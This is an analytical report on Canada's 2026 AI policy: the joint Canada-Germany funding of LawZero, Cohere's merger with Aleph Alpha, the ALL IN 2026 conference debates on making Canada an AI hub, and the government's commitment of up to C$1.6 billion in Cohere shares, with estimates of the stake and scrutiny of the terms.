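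Canada's earlier C$240 million for Cohere was to buy processing power in a data centre belonging to CoreWeave, an American company. For LawZero, at least part of the system will involve Canadian companies. This fits Solomon's speech that morning. As Fortin (2026) summarises it in *Ottawa veut bâtir l’IA au Canada*, the government wants to speed up AI development considerably, provided that Canada keeps more control over its infrastructure, computing capacity and data. One project is not enough to establish that Ottawa has become stricter about who owns the computing hardware.

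### "At the service of the population"

AFP described the ministers' announcement as an alliance for AI "at the service of the population". The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas published the Portuguese version of the story as *Canadá e Alemanha se aliam por uma IA "a serviço da população"* (2026).

The words are from Solomon, who told the conference that AI had reached a "crucial moment" and that Berlin and Ottawa wanted to support technology of this kind. He was speaking in Montréal, so the Portuguese is almost certainly a translation. The natural French equivalent is "au service de la population", but if he was speaking English, he may have used a plainer expression, such as AI that serves people. The exact wording is therefore not a sound basis for an argument.

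AFP sets the announcement against growing concern about the risks that the most advanced models pose to humanity. That debate had intensified since early summer, after a series of incidents and some apocalyptic statements from people in the industry. Solomon argued that no country could deal with these risks alone, and that Canada and Germany were working together to "create an ethical AI, in line with our values". He apparently used the phrase AI at the service of the population to mean AI that is safe and ethical enough to benefit ordinary people. His government's example was LawZero. The phrase also resembles the name of Canada's June strategy, *AI for All*, which suggests a standard government theme more than a new policy.

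AFP quotes no test for whether a system serves the population. Solomon's phrase can cover both whether people can keep control of the system, which a safety researcher might look at, and whether it shortens queues, which a public services minister might look at.

AFP's story doesn't mention Cohere or Aleph Alpha, so it would be a mistake to use the phrase as an official description of the merger. The phrase also fits LawZero better than the merged company, because Cohere sells to banks, telecommunications companies and governments, and the population benefits only if those customers use its products well.

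### How the ministers' arguments compare with the companies'

The argument for independence from American and Chinese suppliers is the closest link between the alliance and the merger. Solomon argued that Canada needs more control at home and partners abroad. In *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’*, Koetsier describes the alliance with Germany as "an alternative to either the hyperscalers or the hegemons", which is similar to Solomon's earlier description. Digital Journal presents the alliance in similar terms in the title of *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026).

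The merger partly supports this argument, since it joins two AI companies from outside the United States and China. But Germany had another candidate in the French company Mistral. Riehl notes that Mistral announced the week before the signing that it was raising €3 billion at a post-money valuation of €21 billion. Mistral is based in the European Union, so it does better than Cohere on the stricter test of whose law binds the provider. Independence from the United States and China therefore doesn't by itself explain why Germany should favour a Canadian buyer. Aleph Alpha's staff, customers and research centre in Germany give the government a more specific reason.

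Solomon wanted Canada to keep more control of its data, while the companies, according to Riehl, were offering customers a way to keep their data in their own country. These aims largely coincide for a Canadian ministry using Cohere's models in a Canadian data centre, but not for a German ministry. The companies' promise is easier to check, because a customer can write the location of its data into a contract.

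The companies also gave the most definite employment figure, a combined headcount of more than 1,000. The merger makes Cohere larger, but taking over another company's employees does not create jobs. The promise to keep the Heidelberg office is more useful to Germany, though the statement includes no job figure for it. LawZero's planned expansion would create new jobs with public money, but these are unrelated to the merger.

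The speakers all appealed to values. Solomon wanted ethical AI in line with "our values", Wildberger spoke of the two countries' "commitment to democracy and values", and Gomez promised to "bring Canadian-German values to this technology which will impact all of us". Aleph Alpha had previously advertised "European values" rather than Canadian-German ones.

This argument is the hardest to assess because democracy and ethics are too general to distinguish Cohere's models from those of an American company that also claims to be ethical. Transparency or compliance with local law would be easier to test. LawZero at least has a technical proposal that follows from its values, which is to build AI without goals of its own, and outsiders can dispute whether that would work.

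The Canadian and German ministers also emphasized different goals. Solomon talked about ethics, public benefit and national control. Wildberger wanted to "turn research into reliable products", an industrial aim close to what he had said about the merger in April. That is a slightly odd way to introduce funding for a research nonprofit, and it would suit Cohere and Aleph Alpha better, since they have products to sell, but AFP presents the remark as being about the alliance.

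Canada's official account was more upbeat than Solomon's remarks on risk. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's AI leadership takes centre stage at ALL IN 2026* (2026) opens by describing AI as "transforming economies and creating new opportunities across industries". Presumably the department was addressing investors, who want to hear about growth, and its minister was addressing a public that wanted reassurance after a summer of reading about AI incidents.

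On the day of the signing, Mark Carney was visiting the European Parliament, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed that Canada become the EU's first "associate member". AFP treats the alliance with Germany as another sign of Canada and Europe moving closer. If that continued, it could help Cohere persuade European governments to treat a Canadian supplier almost like one of their own, a problem it had faced since April. But von der Leyen had only made a proposal, and closer political ties would not by themselves make Cohere European under procurement rules.

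### Doubts about the champion

When asked on stage whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic, Weinbach said yes and added, "That's why we're joining forces." His answer gives a motive for the merger but doesn't show that the added staff and customers will be enough. Koetsier sets a lower standard, writing that the point of Canada's approach is to give Canadians a real choice, not to beat OpenAI. Cohere could meet that standard with smaller models that are good enough for its customers, which seems more realistic than matching the American laboratories in every area.

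A more basic objection is that governments should spend less effort on national champions. *Canada Doesn't Need to Win the AI Race*, a Canadian Science Policy Centre commentary on the June strategy, argues that sovereign computing and national champions offer "prestige", whereas helping ordinary firms adopt AI offers productivity. Canada's economy depends on mid-sized, non-technical firms, where finance chiefs and lawyers often decide whether the company uses AI. The commentary therefore recommends training such people to choose models and classify data.

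Supporters of Cohere could reply that those firms need a trustworthy supplier, and that a domestic one would keep more of the profits in Canada. This is reasonable, but the customers Cohere names are mostly large organisations. Public investment in the company would not obviously help a mid-sized manufacturer with no one on staff who understands AI.

Officials also faced public fear of AI. Several industry leaders at ALL IN argued that Canadian sovereignty depends on building infrastructure quickly and using the country's lead in safe AI to reassure the public, according to Be Giant's *How leaders of Canadian-made AI are working to dampen fears*. On this view, LawZero's safety research could help companies such as Cohere by making the public more willing to accept Canadian AI.

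The two organisations' leaders were giving the public different messages. The day before the announcement, Bengio told AFP that humanity was losing control of AI and called for global protective measures. Kervin reports that Gomez challenged predictions of doom at the conference. The governments could support both men without contradiction, since a country can sell AI and study its dangers. But Solomon's language about ethical AI in response to growing risks was much closer to Bengio's view than to Gomez's, which would have made it a slightly awkward way to introduce the merger.

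In late September, less than two weeks after the signing, Wildberger warned that Germany was becoming more dependent on non-European AI because American companies dominated the field, according to *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026). The warning was consistent with his support for the merger, which he had presented as a way for Germany to develop its own AI. He was also acknowledging that the deal, which had not closed, had not yet changed much.

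The headline of that report translates as "Minister fears growing dependence on non-European AI", a category that would include Cohere's models. If Wildberger wanted AI under European control, Germany would need some say in how Cohere treated its German business after the takeover.

Solomon was back in Berlin by early November for meetings on "advancing AI sovereignty" and cooperation with European partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). By then, the Canadian government had agreed to become a shareholder in Cohere.

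## What ALL IN 2026 heard about making Canada an AI hub

ALL IN has promoted Canadian AI since 2023. In 2026, several of its speakers wanted Canada to become an AI hub, a country where companies come to build, run and sell AI. A hub needs computing power, electricity, researchers, capital, customers and workable rules. Canada's case is strongest on electricity and weakest on customers.

### A trade show with a federal sponsor

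Scale AI, the federally backed innovation cluster, organises the conference, so Ottawa supports it at least indirectly. Scale AI's *ALL IN* describes the conference's purpose as speeding up the responsible adoption of AI and making the Canadian economy more competitive. The Trade Commissioner Service, the federal agency that helps Canadian exporters, treats the conference as a trade show. Its *ALL IN 2026* (2026) invited companies in fields such as digital health, fintech and advanced manufacturing to apply.

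Attendance at ALL IN has more than quadrupled in three years. It rose from 2,300 in 2023 to 4,000 in 2024 (Government of Quebec, 2025), then to more than 6,500 in 2025, according to the Trade Commissioner Service, and 10,000 in 2026, according to the organisers.

BetaKit's sponsored preview advertised more than 260 speakers, including the heads of the telecommunications companies Bell and Telus and people from Nvidia, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's speaker was George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs its programme for national governments. The conference gave several American suppliers a stage even though it was preoccupied with depending less on American technology, and nobody in Montréal was proposing to do without Nvidia's chips.

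Vandals smashed windows at Mila, a Montréal AI research institute, the night before the conference, and protesters gathered outside the venue on the first day, according to Be Giant.

Canada and Germany jointly committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, the only large public sum to come out of the event. No comparable sum from Quebec appears in coverage of the conference. The other big projects speakers discussed were private, and some were still tentative.

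### Computing power and electricity

Aidan Gomez made the boldest claim, arguing that Canada could become "the global superpower in computing infrastructure" because it has a huge landmass, few people, a cold climate and a mostly clean electricity grid. Data centres use a lot of power and turn much of it into heat, so a cold climate makes them cheaper to cool. Gomez thought controlling this infrastructure would give Canada "a massive leverage point" with other countries.

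In BNN Bloomberg's *Build data centres here or ‘rent’ from neighbours, AI minister says* (2026), Evan Solomon makes the argument defensively, warning that Canada will have to buy or rent whatever it does not build or invent itself. He is right, but a data centre in Canada full of American chips only moves the dependence further up the supply chain.

Bell's plan for an AI hub in Saskatchewan is the biggest test of these ideas that speakers mentioned. Bell's chief executive, Mirko Bibic, said the aim was "a completely sovereign ecosystem, a full stack", in which Canadians would create intellectual property, process it and turn it into products at home. Bell puts the site's capacity at 1.2 gigawatts, about five times the 240 megawatts planned for the first stage of Schwarz Group's new data centre in Lübbenau, in eastern Germany. The Lübbenau site could eventually reach 1.1 gigawatts.

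There are two reasons for caution. According to a Digital Journal headline from the day of Bibic's panel, Bell's expansion in Saskatchewan "rests on a memorandum", which normally means a statement of intent and not a firm order. Saskatchewan also generates most of its electricity from natural gas and coal. Gomez was right about Canada's power supply as a whole, but the country has no single grid that would let a data centre in any province draw on Quebec's hydropower.

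Federal funding is small compared with these plans. The C$2 billion compute strategy of 2024 has to support researchers and small firms as well as large projects, and Chrystia Freeland expected Cohere's data centre alone to be worth several billion dollars. Toronto Life reports that the June 2026 strategy allocates billions for data centres and computing infrastructure, but a builder still needs a long-term customer.

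Cohere could be one. Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Cohere joined Bell and two other Canadian companies in a plan to build sovereign AI infrastructure. "Sovereign" here meant at least that the infrastructure would be in Canada. If Cohere trains its models in Canadian-owned data centres, that would do more for Bibic's "full stack" than the earlier federal arrangement, under which Cohere uses an American company's site in Ontario.

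### Researchers

Bibic applied an old Canadian complaint to AI. He thought the country, which has a reputation for exporting raw materials, was also sending resources and skilled people to the United States and buying back the finished products.

Canada has a large AI workforce. Toronto Life, reporting on a separate speech by Solomon, puts the sector at roughly 3,500 AI companies with 150,000 employees. That averages about 43 people per company, so most are probably small. The total must also include many salespeople, managers and ordinary software developers. It is a decent measure of the industry's size, but settling Bibic's point would require counting how many Canadian-trained researchers leave and how many return.

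Yoshua Bengio gave researchers a different reason to stay. He told the conference that LawZero's safer AI could "leapfrog the frontier models" of other countries and give middle powers such as Canada and Germany something to bargain with.

Bengio's claim is very ambitious for the money. Riehl converts Mistral's €3 billion round to C$4.8 billion, sixteen times the most that Canada and Germany may give LawZero. LawZero can't overtake commercial laboratories by outspending them, so it would need a method that gets much more out of the same computing power. Scientist AI might be such a method, but the argument that it is safer is not evidence that it is more capable.

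### Capital

Isabelle Turcotte, ALL IN's chief executive, listed attracting investment among the event's purposes. Cohere showed both success and difficulty in doing so. It was negotiating a funding round that was very large for a Canadian technology company, but the lead investor was Germany's Schwarz Group.

Cohere's funding round illustrates a distinction that the talk of hubs and champions tended to blur, though one round can't establish how often foreigners lead large investments in Canadian AI. A hub can have foreign investors as long as the work happens in Canada, while a national champion has to stay Canadian, even if it does much of its work elsewhere. Schwarz's investment helps Cohere grow, which suits both aims, but part of any future profit will go to Schwarz in Germany.

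### Customers

Be Giant describes Canada as the birthplace of AI, but with one of the lowest AI adoption rates in the world. About 12% of Canadian businesses reported using AI, according to the federal strategy as cited by Toronto Life.

The share of the economy that uses AI is probably well above 12%, because a survey that counts businesses gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and large firms tend to adopt software first. *ALL IN 2026 brings Canada’s AI ambitions into one room* (Kervin, 2026), written shortly before the conference, says Canadian businesses were using AI more widely than a year earlier. Low adoption still matters for a hub, though, because companies that sell to businesses learn from nearby customers. A young Canadian firm without customers nearby has to look for its first clients in the United States, where it may then decide to stay.

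Karsten Wildberger told the audience that there was a huge market for safe, open and reliable models of the kind that Cohere and Aleph Alpha make, and that he could think of "billions of people on this planet" who would love to have them. Neither company sells mainly to individuals, so demand depends largely on how many banks, ministries and manufacturers will pay more, or accept a less capable model, in return for control over their data. Nobody at the conference appears to have offered an estimate of that number.

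### Rules

Solomon applied his argument about building and buying to regulation too, saying "if we don't make the rules here, we've got to follow someone else's". At an earlier ALL IN, according to Global Relay, he similarly argued that Canada must own both the tools and the rules of the digital economy, and that it was Parliament's job to secure this. Canada's previous attempt at a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had died in January 2025, a few months before he became minister.

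Wildberger wanted shared standards and oversight, which he considered essential both for safety and for the most advanced technology. The two positions were harder to reconcile than the ministers' friendly tone suggested. Germany is bound by the European Union's AI Act and can't negotiate separate rules with Ottawa, so shared standards would probably mean Canada moving towards European ones. That might well help Cohere, which could sell the same product in Toronto and Berlin, but it would fall well short of Canada making its own rules. Solomon's answer was that sovereignty means "partnership with shared values" and not isolation.

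### Back a few firms, or many users?

These inputs all draw on the same public money, and Canadians disagree about how to divide it. Some would concentrate it on a few companies that might become large, while others would spread it across research, start-ups and ordinary firms that could be using AI.

In a conversation with Solomon outside the conference, Cam Linke, who heads Amii, a publicly supported AI institute in Alberta, gave a good analogy for concentrating resources. Before the 2010 Winter Olympics, Canada set up a programme called Own the Podium, which steered money towards athletes with a real chance of winning, and it won more medals. Linke believes Canada can now "own the podium in AI" and create perhaps half of the next ten Googles, according to Amii's *Canadian AI at a “hinge moment of history”*.

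The economics of large models favour this approach. Training one costs roughly the same whether a company has ten customers or ten thousand, so a sum that would transform one laboratory could make little difference if split among fifty. A big company can also sign the long-term contracts that get data centres built, and it gives researchers somewhere to work without emigrating.

The analogy has a weakness, because a sports official can look at last season's times, while a minister choosing an AI company has to guess which technology customers will want in five years. Cohere, Canada's national champion, was now buying Aleph Alpha, which had been Germany's.

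The case for spreading the money depends largely on the adoption figure. If only about one business in eight uses AI, helping the other seven adopt any supplier's tools could raise productivity more than a better Canadian model would. The Canadian Science Policy Centre commentary on the June strategy had argued for training finance chiefs and lawyers for much the same reason. Spreading the money also limits the damage when one company fails. But much of the benefit might go to American suppliers, since a newly trained finance chief may buy Microsoft's product.

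Some people reject the choice, including the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argued in the *Globe and Mail* for "nationalized, public AI". The Munk School's *Canada and AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites his article in announcing a debate on the subject. A publicly owned model could not be sold to a foreign buyer, which is the main thing shareholdings and special rights are meant to prevent. But the government would have to build the model and keep improving it at a pace few public bodies have managed.

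Later in September, at the Nrth festival, John Weigelt of Microsoft and Michael Pelosi of Cohere argued that Canada should decide which parts of AI it must control instead of building everything at home (Potter (2026), in *Canada's AI sovereignty question is a supply chain question*). Both companies had an interest in the answer, since Microsoft would like to supply the parts Canada doesn't control and Cohere would like models to be among the parts it does. Their approach is still a more useful starting point than Bibic's proposal for a complete stack. A country that could not afford to build everything would have to rank its dependencies by how much harm a foreign supplier could do by cutting it off and how long a replacement would take.

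### What the merger was supposed to prove

Solomon told the conference that the merger would create the largest AI company outside the United States and China. Whether this was true depended on the measure. By valuation, he was wrong in September. The combined company was worth about C$27 billion at the US$20 billion valuation reported in April, while Mistral was valued at C$33.7 billion in its new round, by Riehl's conversion. Cohere moved slightly ahead only with its Series E, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Solomon may have been thinking of staff, since the merged company would have more than 1,000 employees.

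The merger is good evidence that a Canadian AI company can attract foreign capital and buy a competitor abroad. Canadian technology firms are more often bought by foreign ones. It is much weaker evidence that Canada is becoming a hub, because the customers who made Aleph Alpha worth buying are in Germany, as are many of the added employees, and the research centre will be in Heidelberg. Canada gains a larger head office and perhaps, later, more work for its staff.

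Investment in the other direction would be more convincing, and Robert Jozic, an executive at Schwarz Digits, hinted at it on the sidelines. He said the company was considering adding computing capacity in Canada, where he saw "a lot of similarities" with European requirements, according to *Cohere’s new backer Schwarz Digits is exploring compute capacity in Canada* (Hemmadi, 2026). He suggested that it might work with a Canadian telecommunications company. In the Netherlands, Schwarz's cloud service runs from data centres owned by the telecommunications operator KPN, so a Canadian version might not involve a new building.

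Jozic also said that "the intention is to become a hyperscaler," the kind of company Solomon had been promising to help Canadians avoid.

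## Canada's commitment of up to C$1.6 billion in October 2026

The Canadian government was negotiating to buy a stake in Cohere while its ministers were talking about champions at ALL IN. The *Globe and Mail* reported the talks, which would have valued Cohere at US$20 billion, in September 2026, but they had started by the summer. Patrick Pichette, who sat on Cohere's board until the government hired him in September, later told MPs that he had known about the talks that summer, according to *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026).

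Mark Carney announced on 29 October that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere in exchange for shares. He spoke at the Mila institute in Montréal, with Aidan Gomez and Evan Solomon beside him. The announcement came on the first day of a summit between Canada and the European Union, and Carney had released Canada's first national security strategy in 20 years the same day, McLauchlan reports. He could therefore present the investment to his European guests as part of a wider effort to rely less on the United States.

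### Carney's speech and the written terms

Carney called Cohere a Canadian success story and added, "And now, Canada has a stake in it." The Prime Minister of Canada's release uses more cautious wording, describing a "commitment to making an equity investment" and calling the investment "planned".

Some of the coverage followed the speech. Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, treats the purchase as done, and Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, writes that the government "cut the cheque". The release is more reliable because it says that Canada will invest in stages. It gives no date or amount for the first payment, so Canada may have owned no new shares on the day of the speech.

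Carney also promised Canadians more than the terms do. He promised "affordable, secure, sovereign AI, built in Canada for the benefit of Canadians", but none of Cohere's published commitments concerns prices. BNN Bloomberg's *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (2026) reports that he said Cohere would stay Canadian, but the written promise is only that it will keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters. A company could meet both conditions even if foreigners owned all its shares. Ottawa might still be able to block a foreign takeover under the Investment Canada Act, whether or not it owned shares.

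### The Series E round

Canada's money is part of Cohere's Series E, in which the company hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion). Cohere describes it as the largest private financing for a Canadian technology company. Its previous round raised US$600 million over two closings in 2025, according to *AI company Cohere valued at $35.7B as Canada’s government takes a stake* (McIntyre, 2026), so the Series E could be about eight times as large.

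Schwarz Group leads the round. The other new investors besides Canada are Bell Ventures, which belongs to the telecommunications company Bell, and the investment firm Bullhound Capital. Three earlier backers are investing more: the Canadian venture capital firm Inovia, the chip designer Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures, a fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Only two investors' amounts are public. Schwarz had earlier committed US$600 million, and Canada may contribute up to US$1.14 billion, nearly twice as much. A lead investor usually negotiates the share price, and the others accept it or stay out. If that happened here, Canada, the largest known contributor, relied on a price that another investor had set.

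Schwarz was also in an unusual position to set the price. A buyer of shares normally wants a low price, but Schwarz would also gain from a high one because it already owned more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, whose shareholders would reportedly receive about 10% of the combined company. Schwarz's part of that would be worth at least US$400 million at a valuation of US$20 billion, and more at a higher valuation. Schwarz was investing more than that, so it probably still preferred a low price, but less strongly than an investor with no stake in Aleph Alpha.

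It is unclear how much of the round is complete. Cohere announced a first close on 29 October but declined to say how much investors had committed, Dina reports. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". That should mean more than C$3.5 billion of the C$7 billion round, though investors can commit money at a close and pay it later. Sacra, an investment research firm, rightly warns that a target and a proposed valuation do not establish that the full round is complete.

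Investors are counting on a great deal of growth. BetaKit put Cohere's annual recurring revenue for 2025 at US$240 million, and the company reports growth of more than 165% in the year to September 2026. Because revenue was rising throughout, the September 2025 figure was presumably below US$240 million, which would put the September 2026 figure at no more than about US$640 million. The valuation of US$20.5 billion before the new money is therefore at least 32 times Cohere's annual recurring revenue.

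### How much of Cohere Canada would own

The government has not published a percentage, but if Cohere raises the full C$7 billion, Canada would supply about 23% of the new money. Its stake in Cohere would be much smaller, because the new investors together are buying only a minority of the company.

The C$35.7 billion valuation almost certainly includes the new investment, since Bloomberg's pre-money figure is lower. C$1.6 billion would therefore buy about 4.5% of Cohere. If the valuation excludes the new investment, Cohere would be worth C$42.7 billion once the full round was raised, and Canada would own about 3.7%.

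| Assumption | Value of Cohere afterwards | Canada's share for C$1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| C$35.7 billion is post-money and the round fills | C$35.7 billion | About 4.5% |
| C$35.7 billion is pre-money and the round fills | C$42.7 billion | About 3.7% |
| Post-money, but Cohere raises only C$5 billion | C$33.7 billion | About 4.7% |
| Post-money, then Aleph Alpha's owners receive 10% in new shares | C$39.7 billion | About 4.0% |

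The last row matters because the merger had not closed when Carney spoke. If the valuation covers Cohere alone, the shares that go to Aleph Alpha's owners will dilute all other shareholders, including Canada. If investors were already valuing the combined company, the price accounts for that dilution. In April, the press had used almost the same figure, US$20 billion, for the two companies together, which suggests, but does not prove, that the valuation covers both.

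All four estimates assume that Canada pays the full C$1.6 billion at the Series E price. Until it does, its stake will be smaller than they suggest. The price of the later instalments could matter more than the first payment. If the agreement fixes today's price and Cohere's value then doubles, Canada will pay half of what its later shares are worth. It will pay twice what they are worth if Cohere's value halves instead, unless the agreement lets it stop buying.

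Public bodies already owned part of Cohere. *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers* (Hemmadi, 2025) lists Export Development Canada and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board alongside the Business Development Bank of Canada. Adding their holdings would take the total public interest in Cohere above the estimates here, though the pension board invests for federal employees, not taxpayers in general. The Business Development Bank invested at a valuation of US$7 billion, which has since roughly tripled, so it has done well on paper.

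### What Cohere promised in return

The release lists five commitments. They differ a lot in how easily anyone could tell whether Cohere had kept them.

| Commitment | Deadline | How easy it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 new high-paying technical jobs in Canada | 2030 | Fairly easy, once the starting headcount and "technical" have definitions |
| At least C$1.7 billion for additional computing infrastructure in Canada | 2030 | Fairly easy from contracts and accounts |
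| Canadian incorporation and Canadian headquarters | None given | Easy for incorporation, harder for headquarters |
| Research partnerships, and opportunities for students and recent graduates | None given | Hard, since there is no number |
| Continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body | None given | Hard, since there is no minimum |

The target of a thousand new technical jobs in Canada is demanding, at about twice Cohere's entire workforce in April 2026. Cohere had 450 employees in August 2025, according to The Logic, and over 500 by the following April. Aleph Alpha's engineers shouldn't count, because they work in Germany. But the release does not specify when a job must be created to count as "new", or how long it must last. If the count started in 2025, Cohere would have made some progress before Canada paid anything.

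The C$1.7 billion is described as "additional", so it is separate from the C$725 million computing project that the Government of Canada had agreed to support in 2025. Carney spoke of Cohere investing the money, but the release uses the verb "commit". Cohere might meet that commitment by signing a long lease on someone else's data centre, well before it had paid most of the rent. Trinh reports that Cohere also plans to spend C$4 billion on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. The two sums probably overlap, so adding them together would count some of the money twice.

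The promise to keep a "Canadian headquarters" is consistent with Cohere's description of itself as having two headquarters, in Berlin and Toronto. Cohere could also keep its Toronto headquarters, and even its chief executive there, while moving much of the work elsewhere. The jobs target offers some protection against this until 2030.

Canada's main known means of enforcement is to withhold later instalments. This works well while much of the money is still unpaid, but it would not work after the last payment, and the release doesn't show whether that falls in 2027 or 2030. If the government paid everything in the first two years, it would have nothing to withhold when the jobs deadline arrived and would have to rely on any other penalties in the agreement.

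Withholding the money would also hurt Canada, because the government would own part of Cohere, and losing a large promised investment would make the company less valuable. Other investors would want to know why the payments had stopped. Ministers might therefore prefer to give Cohere more time. This problem is common when public support comes with conditions, and paying in stages reduces it but does not remove it.

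The missing terms include some of the most important ones:

- the milestones that Cohere has to meet before each payment, and whether they are about jobs, revenue or something else
- the type of share, since venture investors often buy preferred shares that pay them back first if a company is sold cheaply
- whether Canada gets a board seat, a vote on a sale or any other control
- how and when Canada can sell its shares, and whether Cohere has to buy them back if it breaks a promise

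### Does any of it depend on the merger?

Aleph Alpha is not named in any of the five commitments, and under the published terms Cohere could abandon the merger and still receive the money. An unpublished clause could make the investment conditional on the merger, but the reasons Carney gave were about Cohere as a Canadian company, namely jobs, computing power and a share in the profits.

The investment still helps the merger. Cohere plans to spend part of the round on expanding abroad, and a buyer with several billion dollars is more reassuring to German officials than one short of cash. Canada also joined a round that had begun as part of a German–Canadian arrangement, because Schwarz first announced its part of the Series E together with the merger plan in April.

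Canada's commitment is best described as support for Cohere that also makes its purchase of Aleph Alpha easier. Counting the whole C$1.6 billion as merger funding would overstate Canada's backing for the deal.

### The cost of a promised job

Canada's commitment comes to up to C$1.6 million for each of the 1,000 jobs. That would be far too much for a grant, but Canada is buying shares, which it may later sell for more or less than it paid. Cohere will spend the money on models and computing power as well as salaries.

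A proper cost per job would divide Canada's loss on the shares, including interest, by the number of jobs that would not have existed without the investment. Suppose Canada sold its shares for C$1.2 billion, and Cohere would have created half of the 1,000 jobs anyway. Ignoring interest and taxes, the cost would be C$400 million for 500 jobs, or C$800,000 each. If Canada sold at a profit, the jobs would have cost it nothing, even if all of them would have existed anyway.

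Nobody can do this calculation yet, because the sale price and the number of extra jobs are both unknown. The number of extra jobs will be hard to estimate even in 2030, because Cohere was growing quickly with private money and would quite likely have hired several hundred engineers in Canada without the government's help.

### Why should the government own shares?

Canada's Conservatives, the main opposition party, asked this within days. Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP, welcomed Cohere's growth but told McIntyre (in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*) that he didn't know why the government had to be on its "cap table" (list of shareholders). He argued that if the terms were good, Canada's large pension plans and technology investors should have been willing to supply the money, and asked, "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this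 case?"

The government describes its investment as commercial, but an investor who wants only a return would not normally ask for 1,000 jobs in one particular country. The condition adds little if Cohere would have created those jobs anyway. Otherwise, it costs Cohere something, and Canada is accepting a somewhat worse return for a public purpose, which is respectable for a government but not purely commercial.

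François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, gave the government's answer at the Canadian Club of Ottawa on 2 November. *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (Riehl, 2026) reports that he called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do", noted that other countries support their AI companies and argued that "scale matters" in strategic industries. Solomon's argument is about keeping companies in Canada. *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) links the policy to two AI chip companies, Taalas and Tenstorrent, as examples of firms that foreigners buy or that move to the United States. Solomon told Soltys that his own job was to give such companies reasons to stay.

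That argument would be stronger with evidence that Cohere had considered leaving Canada. The company was telling customers that being outside the United States was an advantage, so moving there would have damaged its sales pitch. A foreign takeover was the more realistic danger, and the published terms do not directly address one. Canada may have obtained a veto or a right to buy shares first, which would answer much of this criticism, but it has not said so publicly.

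Jim Balsillie, former co-CEO of the BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, raised a different objection, arguing that the Cohere deal undermines the case for strategic government investment. A person can support government investment in technology and still think this deal was a bad way to do it.

### One very large bet

Scott thinks the commitment is probably the largest federal equity investment ever in a single private technology company. It is more than three times the size of the C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which the June strategy created for many firms. With C$1.6 billion, Canada could have invested C$10 million in each of 160 companies.

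If Cohere returned to its September 2025 valuation of US$7 billion, a 4.5% stake would be worth about C$440 million, a loss of nearly C$1.2 billion. Valuations of young companies do move that much, and Cohere's had just risen by as much.

Supporters can reply that splitting the money would not have produced another developer of large models, because building them takes a lot of capital in one company. Investing in stages also limits the loss if the company runs into trouble early. And C$1.6 billion is about 6% of the government's planned C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund, so the investment would look less concentrated beside a full portfolio. But the government has not presented the Cohere stake as part of that fund, and most of the portfolio does not exist yet.

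The government's connections with Cohere also make its risks overlap. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, who had criticised the equity policy in June, said "Ottawa is becoming the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator". If Cohere fails, the government could lose its shares, part of its computing investment and a supplier at the same time. While Cohere is still operating, officials might hesitate to impose a rule that would lower its value. An independent body could hold the shares and vote them without instructions from the ministers who write AI policy. This would help with the reluctance to regulate, but not with the overlapping losses.

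### Secrecy and a former director

Canada Development Investment Corporation (CDEV), a government-owned company, negotiated the deal and declined to disclose the terms. CDEV has done this kind of work since 1982 and describes itself in *Advancing Canada's economic prosperity* as the government's "trusted advisor and active asset manager". Using professional negotiators was sensible, but it means that the people who know the terms best are not accountable to voters.

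Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative critic for AI, asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what influence they would have and what would happen if the company was sold or broke its promises. Venture capitalists who spoke to Scott had similar questions about the terms. The public is in effect investing in Cohere, and any investor would ask these questions first.

Private investors rarely publish their agreements, and there are good reasons to keep parts of this one confidential. For example, a rival could learn about Cohere's plans from its revenue milestones. Publishing Canada's percentage stake, its voting rights or the conditions for a sale seems less likely to do harm. The release includes a promise of "regular reporting" on jobs and investment, but not a promise to make the reports public. In late November, Soltys was still asking how much Canadians could expect to know about the government's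 technology holdings.

The secrecy also made Pichette's position more awkward. He is a former chief financial officer of Google and comes from Inovia, one of Cohere's investors. In September, Carney chose him to run Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that will modernise public services and use federal purchasing to support Canadian technology companies. In November 2025, he had urged the government to declare Cohere a national champion.

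Conservative MPs questioned him on 19 November 2026. He told them that he had left Cohere's board when he took the job, had not been in contact with the company since and had played no part in Inovia's latest investment. The agency's chief operating officer would handle decisions about Cohere. His Inovia investments would go "in the coming weeks" into a blind trust, in which a trustee manages a person's assets without telling them what is bought or sold.

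There is no evidence that Pichette influenced the C$1.6 billion decision, but his holdings went into a blind trust only after he had been in the job for about two months and Ottawa had already announced its investment. He told MPs he had no idea whether Inovia still owned shares in Cohere, although the October announcement named Inovia as a participant in the round. A blind trust works best for shares that the trustee can sell quickly. Stakes in venture funds are usually hard to sell, so he could reasonably guess that he still had an interest in Cohere's success.

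### Nvidia and the meaning of "sovereign"

The stake held by Nvidia, an American company, is by itself a weak objection to calling Cohere a "sovereign" AI company. A minority shareholder can't normally tell a company what to do, and Trinh cites a count of more than 60 investors in Cohere. If ownership is the test, the combined holdings of Schwarz, Nvidia, Prosperity7 and other foreign investors matter more than any single stake. An anonymous source told BetaKit in April that Cohere would stay majority Canadian-owned, but that is not among the five public commitments.

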